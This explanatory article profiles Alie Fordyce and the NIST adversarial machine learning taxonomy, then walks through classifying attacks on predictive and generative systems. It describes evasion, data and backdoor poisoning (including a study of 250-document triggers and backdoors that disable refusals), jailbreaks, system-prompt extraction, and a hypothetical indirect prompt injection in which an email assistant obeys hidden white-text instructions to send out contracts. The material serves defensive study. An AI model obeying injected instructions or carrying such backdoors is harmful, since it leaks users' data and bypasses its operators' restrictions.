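# Alie Fordyce and the NIST taxonomy of adversarial machine learning

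## Who Alie Fordyce is and how the NIST report was written

Alie Fordyce is an AI security researcher who co-authored three versions of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference report on adversarial machine learning. This field studies deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The report sorts the attacks into classes, sets a term for each, and describes the defences and their limits. The 2024 edition came out in January 2024, although its number is NIST AI 100-2e2023. The 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025, followed in March 2025. The 2026 draft, NIST SP 2400-102e2026, has been open for public comment since 9 November 2026.

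### What the report is for

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods, test methods, technical standards and guidelines, and it has no power to license or fine AI companies. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) describe that year's edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* as an informative reference for voluntary use. They add that it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence, so following it does not by itself protect a company in court. The report is intended for people who design, build, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems.

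A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. During training, developers fit the model to those examples. During deployment, the finished model processes inputs from users or the outside world. Predictive AI outputs a label, score or forecast for an input, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces new text, images, code or other content, as a chatbot does.

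Systems that learn from data can be attacked in ways that ordinary software can't. An attacker can alter the model by altering its training examples. Even someone who can only use the finished product may do harm, because inputs that the operator allows can make the model give a wrong answer or leak private information. Vassilev and colleagues cite image-recognition systems that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs. They also warn that the more often a piece of personal information appears in the training data, the more likely a language model is to leak it.

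A taxonomy of such attacks mainly helps people communicate. If a tester, a software vendor and a regulator each mean something different by "poisoning", they cannot compare findings or write a requirement that all will read the same way. NIST wants the report to supply common terms for later standards and practice guides. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions: the type of system (predictive or generative), the learning method and the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities, and the attacker's knowledge. Suppose someone slips mislabelled photographs into a public collection and a carmaker later trains a sign-recognition model on it. The system is predictive and the attack happens during training. The attacker wants signs misread, controls a small part of the data, and may know nothing about the carmaker's model.

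Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidental faults, such as biased data or design errors, from the report, even where an attacker might exploit them. They leave attacks on the underlying computing platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. They do not estimate how likely any attack is, and they do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because they consider this too dependent on how a system is used. An organisation can learn from the report what kinds of attack exist, but has to work out for itself which ones to worry about first.

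### Fordyce's career

The title page of the 2024 edition lists Fordyce at Robust Intelligence, a company that sold testing and protection for AI models. Fordyce led product policy at the company, according to the biography on Splunk's *Alie Fordyce's Blog Posts*, and before that did research and made policy recommendations on AI transparency at the Wilson Center, a policy research institute in Washington.

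Cisco, the networking company, then bought Robust Intelligence. NIST's page for the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists both Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, the other author from Robust Intelligence, under Cisco. NIST replaced the file on 1 April 2025 to update affiliations after companies were acquired and institutions renamed. At Cisco, Fordyce worked as an AI researcher for Foundation AI, the company's AI security group, and a later byline lists Fordyce as a product manager.

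By November 2026 Fordyce had moved again, this time to ElevenLabs, a company best known for AI voice generation. The 2026 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Xander Davies and Maia Hamin, lists this affiliation. The move must be fairly recent, since Fordyce was still signing as a Cisco employee in or after March 2026.

Fordyce has thus worked on the report while at companies with a commercial interest in its subject. Robust Intelligence sold an "AI Firewall" that intercepts malicious inputs to generative models, and input filtering is among the defences that the report covers. Such interests are common in security standards work, where much of the expertise is in industry, and this report also has authors from government and a university. Readers cannot tell how much any one author shaped the text. Vassilev and colleagues state in the 2024 edition that the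 authors contributed equally, and they do not credit chapters to individuals, so the report's definitions and judgements belong to the whole group.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

NIST first attempted such a taxonomy several years before Fordyce became involved. In October 2019 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* as draft NIST IR 8269. NIST took comments on the draft from 30 October to 16 December but never finalized it.

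One detailed response came from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers thought that NIST had relied too narrowly on academic papers. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, by April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague, start from the security engineering principle that a system can be secure only relative to a stated security policy.

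The SEI researchers give the example of a model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a small image of each one. At a door with a badge reader, policy requires everyone who enters to have a badge and a PIN, and the saved images help auditors. In a pharmacy that uses the same model to count its queue, the saved images violate a policy that protects customers' identities. If winter hats cause the model to miss people, an intruder in a hat can slip through the door behind an employee, which is a security failure. In the pharmacy, the count is wrong but nobody's security suffers, and the researchers held that this is true even if someone designs the hat to fool the model. On this view, an organisation cannot use a catalogue of ways to fool algorithms to determine which of them amount to a breach.

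They also found that the draft covered too little of a working system. Operators often keep a set of benchmark data to check that a deployed model still performs well. An attacker who corrupts that set can make a sound model look faulty, so the owner wastes money on retraining. The 2019 draft had a label for this attack but not for the reverse, in which the corrupted data makes a failing model look sound and people go on trusting it.

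The SEI researchers also criticized the draft's wording. Several definitions applied only to classifiers, which are models that assign inputs to categories. For example, an attack counted as poisoning only if it raised the number of misclassified samples, although an attacker can also corrupt a system that sorts unlabelled data into groups. The researchers accepted that most published work dealt with classifiers, but they wanted NIST to state the gap openly because owners of other kinds of system might otherwise underestimate their risk. They also pointed out that some of the draft's terms conflicted with definitions NIST had already adopted for cybersecurity.

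More than three years passed before the next version. NCCoE was still reviewing comments in December 2020. In March 2023, a new draft by Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST superseded IR 8269. Oprea and Vassilev (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, thank the SEI for its comments, along with the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's federal information security office, Google and others.

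They addressed part of the SEI's criticism. Their draft covers systems that learn from labelled data, from unlabelled data and by trial and reward, and it makes the attacker's goals one of its dimensions. But the SEI researchers had used "goals" for what an adversary ultimately wants, such as money, espionage or standing among hackers. In NIST's scheme the goals are technical, such as making a system unusable, making it wrong, or extracting protected information from it. Oprea and Vassilev also still built on a survey of the research literature and excluded attacks on the computing platform. The SEI's central point about security policies therefore still applies to anyone who uses the report. The pharmacy and the building with the badge reader would look up the same entry but need to draw different conclusions from it.

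NIST accepted comments on this draft from 8 March to 30 September 2023, a far longer period than in 2019. Oprea and Vassilev expected to revise the text regularly. They noted that a search of one preprint server for 2021 and 2022 had found more than 5,000 references on the subject, too many for an exhaustive survey.

Fordyce and Anderson joined for the final version, which NIST's editorial board approved on 2 January 2024. The 2023 draft had a single taxonomy for all AI systems, with four dimensions. The 2024 edition adds the type of system as a fifth and has separate chapters for predictive and generative AI. Robust Intelligence (2024) called the new generative taxonomy the most notable change in the revision. The statement of equal contribution gives no reason to credit the generative AI chapter to the two newcomers from industry. NIST presented the edition as a collaboration among government,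 academia and industry, and warned that there is "no silver bullet" among the defences.

Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of what was then the US AI Safety Institute joined as authors for the 2025 edition. Both institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. The group expanded the part on generative AI and put an index of attack techniques at the front, so that other documents can refer to a single entry. In June 2025 NIST recorded an error on one of the preliminary pages, which it plans to correct in a future update.

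Besides having a new number, the 2026 draft no longer lists Anderson as an author, and it lists Hamin under NIST. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions as well as producing text, and has added a separate index of attacks on them. NIST also writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the earlier editions have "AI", and does not explain the change in its notice. The new term does not mean that the taxonomy applies only to machines more capable than people. The abstract is otherwise close to the earlier ones, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems".

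Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026. NIST already calls the AI 100-2 series historical, but the 2025 edition remains the latest finished text until NIST finalizes the successor to the series. The wording of the 2026 draft will probably change, which matters to anyone who cites it in a contract or an internal standard.

### Fordyce's policy writing

Little policy writing outside the report carries Fordyce's name. The main pieces are four co-written posts, one on Cisco's blog and three on the blog of Splunk, a software company that Cisco owns.

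Robust Intelligence published a good deal on policy while Fordyce worked there, but the posts do not carry Fordyce's name. Its *AI Governance Policy Roundup (February 2024)* (2024) lists early results of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, including a requirement that developers of powerful systems report safety results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Another post, *AI Security Insights from Hackers on the Hill* (2024), is a first-person account of meetings between security experts and congressional staff. It is probably by someone other than Fordyce, since the writer credits the NIST taxonomy to "my colleagues".

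On Cisco's blog, Anderson and Fordyce argue for shared terms. They say companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to secure it, and cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. In their view, a common taxonomy helps security teams classify new techniques, helps American and British institutions work along the same lines, and leads to better-informed standards and policies. The survey is good evidence that many organisations are unprepared, but it does not show that a shared vocabulary would make them better prepared, and Anderson and Fordyce give no example of an organisation that it helped. Much of their text repeats the company's unsigned announcement of the 2024 edition. They recommend practical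 measures, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and validating datasets, and take no position on any law.

The three Splunk posts, which Fordyce wrote with the security researcher Lauren Stemler, address the narrower problem that organisations often do not know where their AI models came from. One team may adapt a public model to a task, a second may compress the result into a smaller model, and a third may merge that with other components and release it under a new name. The model's origin can be lost this way even if nobody hides it. In *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*, Stemler and Fordyce recommend that an organisation first list the models it runs and the models those derive from. They recommend that it then check which laws, contracts and internal rules depend on a model's origin, and evaluate tools that can trace it.

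The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which is already law, bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, had a draft clause that would require contractors to use AI developed in the United States and ban foreign components. Stemler and Fordyce report both measures as signs of where regulation is going and endorse neither. They want each organisation to set its own policy, and they accept that some will reasonably decide that origin does not matter to them.

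In *How Provenance Enables Responsible Open-Source AI Governance*, Stemler and Fordyce suggest that a company that cannot reconstruct every model's full history should ask for records when a model comes in, when staff adapt it, and when someone approves it for use. The records should cover how the model was made, who supplied it, what it derives from, its licence and its known vulnerabilities. In support, they cite the European Union's AI Act, which they describe as requiring developers of certain models to provide their training data. That overstates the duty. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content, and it exempts many open-source models from some of the documentation requirements. They also cite the White House's AI Action Plan, which favours open models but is a policy statement that does not require private companies to keep such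 records.

In *Navigating the Hidden Legal Risks of AI Model Licensing*, a post about private contracts, Fordyce and Stemler warn that a licence may forbid use once a company passes a certain size or revenue, let the supplier disable the model remotely, or make the user liable for faults that arose in training. Some licences incorporate terms from a web page that the supplier can rewrite without notice. They advise interpreting each licence before deployment and keeping a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product.

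These recommendations relate in particular to a warning in the 2024 edition of the NIST report, where Vassilev and colleagues write that organisations which build on other people's models may take in malicious changes along with them. With the kind of inventory that Stemler and Fordyce propose, a company could identify which of its products contain a model later found to be compromised. The inventory would not reveal the tampering itself, because a model with a well-documented origin can still have a hidden flaw.

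## How to classify an attack on a predictive system

The type of system is the first of the taxonomy's five dimensions. If the system is predictive, the other four can serve as questions to ask in order. The definitions used here are from the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues. The stage and the objective are usually enough to classify the attack broadly as evasion, poisoning or a privacy attack. The attacker's capabilities and knowledge narrow the classification further and give some idea of who could have carried out the attack.

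### The four questions

An attack can be classified by the stage of learning at which it acts. During training, an attacker may tamper with the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code, all of which counts as poisoning. After deployment, the attacker usually works through the model's inputs and outputs, as in evasion and privacy attacks. It helps to ask whether the attacker changed the model or only the inputs it was given. A model already in service can still be poisoned, because many operators keep retraining their models. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to poison its spam filter, which was already in use but which Google was still updating on incoming mail.

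One way to classify an attack is by what the attacker wants to break. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. That includes making a model wrong so often that nobody can use it, even if it still answers promptly. An attack on integrity makes the model give answers that suit the attacker, often in only a few cases. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. Security specialists would normally call this confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues follow the research field in calling it privacy. Stealing a model therefore counts as a privacy compromise even if the model reveals nothing about any person.

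Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have: control of training data, control of the model, control of test inputs (those the deployed model receives), control of source code, query access, and "label limit". Query access means the attacker can submit inputs and see the answers. Label limit is a restriction, because the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to some malware-sharing services, but antivirus software then decides whether to label it malicious. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction "clean-label".

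One way to classify an attack is by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's answers to queries. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or which features a bank computes from each payment.

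The table shows how the main attacks fit these questions. Every index number in it begins with "NISTAML".

| Attack | Stage | Objective | What the attacker needs | Index number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Control of test inputs; query access in the black-box form | .022, .025 |
| Energy-latency (inputs that make the model slow or costly to run) | Deployment | Availability | Query access | .014 |
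| Availability poisoning | Training | Availability | Control of training data | .013, .012 if clean-label |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Integrity | Control of training data | .024 |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Control of training data and test inputs, or of source code | .023, .021 if clean-label |
| Model poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of the model | .011, .026 |
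| Data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference | Deployment | Privacy | Query access, sometimes the model itself | .032, .033, .034 |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Query access | .031 |

In June 2025, NIST recorded an error on page x, where the index of predictive attacks begins. It is worth checking an attack's number against the heading of the attack's section before citing it.

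### Evasion

An evasion attacker leaves the model alone and changes an input. To a model, an input is a list of numbers, or features, such as the brightness of each pixel. Let f be the model, x an input that it classifies correctly, and y the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every feature i.

Here dᵢ is the change to feature i, and e is the largest change allowed to any one feature. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t needs f(x + d) = t instead.

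In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why a small e can be enough, starting with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a fraud detector works this way, with 100 features, each weighted +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means fraud. One fraudulent payment scores +0.4. The attacker may move each feature by at most 0.05, so they lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one. Each move takes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 off the score. Together the 100 moves take off 0.5, so the payment scores −0.1 and passes as genuine.

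In general, the largest possible shift is e × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of features. The total shift grows with the number of features, even though the limit on each one stays the same. The attacker could move the score by up to 0.05 with 10 features of this kind and up to 50 with 10,000. Random changes of the same size do far less because most of them cancel out. In the example with 100 features, they would typically move the score by about 0.05 in either direction.

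Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a simple linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. The alterations shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits easily. For neural networks, which are not linear overall, the researchers calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifted it a fixed amount in that direction. One network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They concluded that these networks behave linearly enough for many small changes to add up.

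This calculation requires the model's parameters, so an attack that uses it is white-box. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the useful directions from its scores, or search using only its final answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, build the attack against it, and then try the same attack on the real model.

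An attack often transfers in this way because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so changes that lower one model's score mostly lower another's. Suppose a second fraud detector has weights of the same size as the first, and 80 of the 100 have the same sign. The attacker's changes then lower its score on 80 features and raise it on 20, for a net shift of 0.3. That is less than the shift of 0.5 on the first detector, but enough to reverse any score below 0.3.

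Goodfellow and colleagues checked whether models also make the same mistakes by giving two simpler models altered digits that had fooled a deep network. A linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. A much less linear model did so in 54.3% of such cases. This supports their explanation, though they accept that it does not account for every shared mistake. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which Oprea co-wrote, found that transfer depends on the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity, for poisoning as well as evasion. Keeping a model secret therefore gives limited protection against either.

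The formal problem describes research attacks better than most criminal ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers looked at 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimization. In another case, according to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. This is evasion because the man changed the input and left the model as it was, even though a wig is not a small change to each pixel. The size limit e is useful for measuring a model's robustness, but an incident does not have to satisfy it to count as evasion.

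### Poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a model perform worse on inputs in general. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. An attacker can also flip the labels on training examples, but may have to flip a large share of them. Operators usually notice such attacks because the model's accuracy falls.

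Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, so overall accuracy hardly changes. An attacker who controls labels can add a few copies of the target with the wrong label. Without that control, the attacker has to craft examples whose labels look right but that still lead the model to the wrong answer. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes such attacks that use less than 0.1% of the training data. A variant, subpopulation poisoning, affects every input that shares certain features, such as all customers in one age group and region.

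In backdoor poisoning, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger. The 2017 attack BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The model then put any image with the patch into that class. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The attacker has to both plant the trigger during training and present it to the deployed model.

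Model poisoning alters the model directly rather than through its training data. It is most common in research on federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. A participant can send a malicious update. Suppliers can also tamper with a model before they deliver it.

In NIST's announcement of the 2024 edition, Oprea said that attackers can mount poisoning attacks "by controlling a few dozen training samples". Fifty samples would be 0.05% of a training set of 100,000. The remark fits targeted and backdoor attacks best. A few dozen samples may not be enough to ruin a large model's general accuracy, since Vassilev and colleagues note that some availability attacks need a large share of the data or of the participants. Getting even a few samples into a company's private training data may also be difficult, though it is much easier if the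 company collects data from the public.

### Privacy attacks

Data reconstruction recovers the content of individual records. The original attacks used published statistics. Each total or average limits what the underlying records can be, and enough of them can determine the records. The US Census Bureau studied this risk in its own data and changed how it released the 2020 census. Attacks on trained models vary in what they recover. Model inversion produces something typical of a class, such as a face that resembles a person in the training set, but not an actual training photograph. One attack did recover a specific record, but it assumed the attacker already had all the others.

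Membership inference only establishes whether a particular record was in the training set, but even that can be harmful if the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease. Models usually have lower error on examples they were trained on. In a simple attack, the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses that the record was in the training set if the error is below the average for training examples.

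Property inference reveals facts about the training dataset as a whole, such as the fraction of a lender's records that came from a certain ethnic group. This can expose something the lender wanted to keep secret even if no individual's record leaks.

In model extraction, an attacker submits many queries to try to work out the model's parameters or train a copy that performs about as well. An exact copy is generally not possible, but an approximate one may be enough, because the attacker can use it as the substitute model in an evasion attack. An incident that combines the two attacks should get two entries, because the objective is privacy in the first and integrity in the second.

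### A worked case: one merchant's missed frauds

In an invented case, a bank's model scores card payments and sends the most suspicious ones to investigators. The bank retrains the model every month. In May, customers start to dispute payments that the model let through at one online shop. Everywhere else, the model catches as much fraud as before.

The bank should first rule out an accident, which the taxonomy does not cover. Perhaps the shop changed its payment software and one of the model's features now arrives blank. If someone did cause the misses, the objective is integrity, since the model still works for everyone else and gives the answer the criminals want. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against card fraud detection, adds that such criminals don't need to make a payment look normal to a person. Investigators see only the payments the model ranks as most suspicious, so a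 fraud that evades the model may never reach them.

The stage is harder to determine. In an evasion attack, the criminals would adjust the amount and timing of each payment until the model let it through. In a poisoning attack, they might have made hundreds of small purchases at the shop in April with their own cards. Nobody disputes those payments, so the bank records them as genuine, and the May model learns that the shop is safe. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that when a bank retrains its model, the most recent data can have a disproportionate effect, which would help the criminals.

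The most informative test is to run the missed payments through the April model, with each card's history restored to its state at the time. If the April model catches them and the May model does not, something changed the model, which makes poisoning more likely. If both miss them, evasion is the better explanation, although both would also miss a new type of fraud.

The bank can also take known frauds from other shops, change only the shop's identity to this one, and score them again. If the scores fall sharply, the model rates payments as safer because they come from this shop. That does not prove poisoning, because a shop with a long honest record would also get lower scores, and criminals who exploit that record are evading the model. If the April model did not lower scores for this shop, the case for poisoning is much stronger. The bank can then retrain the model without the shop's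 April payments and see whether it catches the frauds again.

Some tools automate part of this search through poison forensics, which means tracing a wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that two such methods did less well on unbalanced training data, and fraud data is very unbalanced because nearly all payments are genuine. A successful trace also cannot show that anyone planted the examples on purpose. To establish that, the bank would have to look at who held the cards and whether the purchases make sense as ordinary shopping.

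Suppose that the April model catches the frauds, the May model misses them, removing the April payments solves the problem, and the cards lead back to one group. The attack then took place during training and aimed to violate the model's integrity. The group controlled some of the training data but not the labels, which came from the bank's own dispute process. It may have known nothing about the model except that the bank retrains it on recent payments, so the attack is close to black-box. The best match is clean-label targeted poisoning (.024) aimed at a subpopulation.

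If the tests had indicated evasion, the entry would probably be black-box evasion (.025). The bank would expect to find a series of trial payments, because the criminals could not have calculated the right changes in advance. They cannot alter fixed details of a card, and they generally do not know the past payments that feed into its score. Each trial payment could also get the card blocked.

Some of these categories are hard to tell apart even with good evidence. If the group sends its frauds through the shop because it has taught the model to treat the shop as safe, the shop's identity works as a trigger, and one could reasonably call this a backdoor (.021). *Poison Frogs!* notes that some poisoning attacks, like evasion, require the attacker to alter inputs to the deployed model. Evasion can also lead to poisoning without further effort by the criminals. If a cardholder never notices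 a fraudulent payment, the bank may record it as genuine and train the next model on it.

The attacker's objective can also be debatable. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on detectors that protect industrial control systems, in which the attacker imitates faulty sensor signals while the detector is retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. They list this under availability poisoning, although its effect is much like that of the attack on the bank's model, which this classification puts under integrity. Two careful analysts could therefore label the same incident differently, but if the report answered all four questions, they could see where they disagree.

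## How to classify an attack on a generative system or an agent

The questions about stage, objective, capabilities and knowledge also apply to generative systems, but they have more possible answers. A generative model goes through more steps before anyone uses it, and several organisations often share the work. Once deployed, it may read documents and operate other software. Its developer may have trained it to refuse certain requests, and some attackers want to undo that training.

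### What changes when a system generates content

Training usually has two parts. In pre-training, a developer fits the model to huge amounts of text, images or other data, much of it from the public internet. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often using people's ratings of its answers, to make it more useful and less likely to produce harmful output. Many companies then build products on the same model, and Vassilev and colleagues warn in the 2025 edition that a weakness in it can therefore affect a wide range of applications.

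Deployment is also more complicated. The company that builds an application usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with each request. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. In an agent, the software also carries out actions that the model chooses, such as searching the web or running code, and returns the results so that the model can choose the next action.

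A generative model receives instructions and data through a single channel. When a recruiter asks an assistant to summarise a CV, the model receives the system prompt, the request and the CV together. If the CV contains an instruction to praise the candidate, the model may follow it. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command.

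The NIST taxonomy lists four capabilities for attacks on generative systems. Attacks on predictive systems can also involve three of these, which are control of training data, control of the model, and query access. The new one is resource control, the ability to change material that the model will read while in use. Anyone who can send email to a company has some resource control over an assistant that reads the company's mail. Control of the model is easier to get than it used to be, because some developers publish their models' parameters and others let customers fine-tune a model over the internet.

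The three objectives of availability, integrity and privacy still apply, along with a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around technical restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use, such as those meant to prevent output that could harm others. Vassilev and colleagues do not sort misuse by type of harm, because the same techniques often work whatever the developer was trying to prevent. Misuse in this sense requires a restriction to get around. If a model without safeguards helps someone write a fraudulent email, the use is harmful but nobody has attacked the model. Whether a request is a misuse violation can therefore depend on which company's model receives it.

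The 2025 edition divides attacks on generative systems into three groups, mainly by how the attacker reaches the model. The index numbers again begin with "NISTAML".

| Group | How the attacker reaches the model | Stage | Capability | Main index numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack | Through data or a model that other people will use | Training, with effects in deployment | Control of training data or of the model | .013, .023, .024, .051 |
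| Direct prompting attack | As its user | Deployment | Query access | .018 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Through material that it reads | Deployment | Resource control | .015 |

### Supply-chain attacks

Like all developers, AI developers depend on other people's software, but they also depend on other people's data and models. Vassilev and colleagues focus on data poisoning and model poisoning, the attacks that exploit how models learn.

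Some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace the content, so that everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. An attacker may also be able to poison fine-tuning data, since developers often collect example answers and ratings from large numbers of people. Poisoning could create a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals when a prompt contains a certain word or phrase, or it could make a coding assistant suggest insecure code.

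In model poisoning, the attacker offers other developers a model that already contains a flaw. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both fine-tuning by a later user and additional safety training, so a company that adapts a downloaded model can't count on its own training to remove them.

Researchers have often described poisoning in terms of the share of training data that an attacker controls. If success depends on that share, an attacker should need more documents to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. Davies co-wrote both this paper and the NIST report.

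The researchers pre-trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They increased the training data in proportion to model size, from about 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual data, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

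The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Matching the share used in the smallest model would have taken roughly 5,400 documents.

This is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a model, at least up to 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial systems. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice, and the pre-training experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or leak data. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the researchers planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The researchers could put these examples straight into the training set, whereas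 a real attacker would have to get documents collected and past any filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the rest of training.

The gibberish attack is also awkward to classify. It takes place in pre-training and requires control of training data. It makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears, which suggests an availability attack. But the index for generative systems lists backdoor poisoning (.023) under integrity and privacy, and only general data poisoning (.013) under availability as well. An analyst could reasonably record the attack as .013 and mention the backdoor in a note.

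### Direct prompting attacks

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user. The 2025 edition distinguishes two overlapping types. In direct prompt injection, the user's text competes with higher-trust instructions, such as the system prompt. A jailbreak gets around restrictions on what the model may produce.

Vassilev and colleagues divide the techniques by how the attacker finds a prompt that works:

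- Optimization-based attacks use a search algorithm to find text that makes the model comply. They are close relatives of evasion attacks on predictive systems, and some of the results likewise transfer from models with public parameters to closed ones.
- Manual attacks usually exploit one of two weaknesses. The attacker may set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Or the attacker may put a request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training did not cover.
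- In automated red teaming, one model writes prompts, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the attack worked. Some versions hold a long conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates.

Misuse is the best-known purpose of such attacks, but users can also try to extract private information. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. A company may regard its prompt as a trade secret. The same methods can extract documents that an application has retrieved for the model. Extracting personal data is less reliable. Some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, but they could attribute an address to the wrong person. Extraction generally works better the more the attacker already knows. Researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles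 by giving a model one sentence, letting it continue, and repeating the process.

When the model controls software, a direct attack can also violate integrity. For example, a customer might get a shopping assistant to send the shop's database a command that the shop never meant to allow.

### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions where the model will read them, and the user is often the victim. These instructions can damage availability by telling the model to do a slow task before answering or not to use its search tool. They can damage integrity by making it summarise a source wrongly, hide a source or recommend a fraudulent product. They can compromise privacy by, for example, making a chatbot coax users into revealing their names and then pass the names on.

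In knowledge base poisoning, an attacker adds a document to the collection that a retrieval system searches. In one case, a single document was enough to produce several kinds of harm. Despite the name, Vassilev and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker changes what the model reads, not the model itself. The system should recover if the operator deletes the document, whereas deleting a poisoned training document does not undo what a model has already learned from it.

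### A worked case: the email assistant

In a hypothetical case, an employee of an engineering firm asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message looks like a routine supplier notice but also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to find the firm's contracts and send them to an outside address. The assistant can open the employee's files and send mail, and it follows the instructions.

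The attack takes place during deployment. Its main objective is to compromise privacy, although it also violates integrity, because the assistant carried out a task that nobody at the firm had given it. The sender controlled one email, which counts as resource control, and may have known only that the firm used an assistant. The attack is therefore a black-box indirect prompt injection. The closest entry in the index is "compromising connected resources" (.039), where Vassilev and colleagues give a very similar example of a model in an email program forwarding messages to an attacker's inbox.

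The firm can test this conclusion on a copy of the mailbox, with outgoing mail switched off, by running the same request with and without the suspicious message. It should repeat each version several times, because generative models can respond differently to the same input. If the assistant tries to send the contracts only when the message is present, the message is very probably the cause. If the message contains no instructions, only an odd phrase that triggers the same behaviour, the firm should suspect a backdoor. The classification would then also include a supply-chain attack during training, and the firm would have to stop trusting the model as well as the sender.

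Now suppose the employee typed the same instructions. The stage is still deployment, but the capability becomes query access and the group becomes direct prompting (.018). The objective depends on what the employee was allowed to do:

- If the assistant could open contracts that the employee could not, the employee used it to get restricted information, and the objective is privacy.
- If the firm had set the assistant to refuse to send contracts outside and the employee talked it into doing so, the employee got around a technical restriction, and misuse may be the better label.
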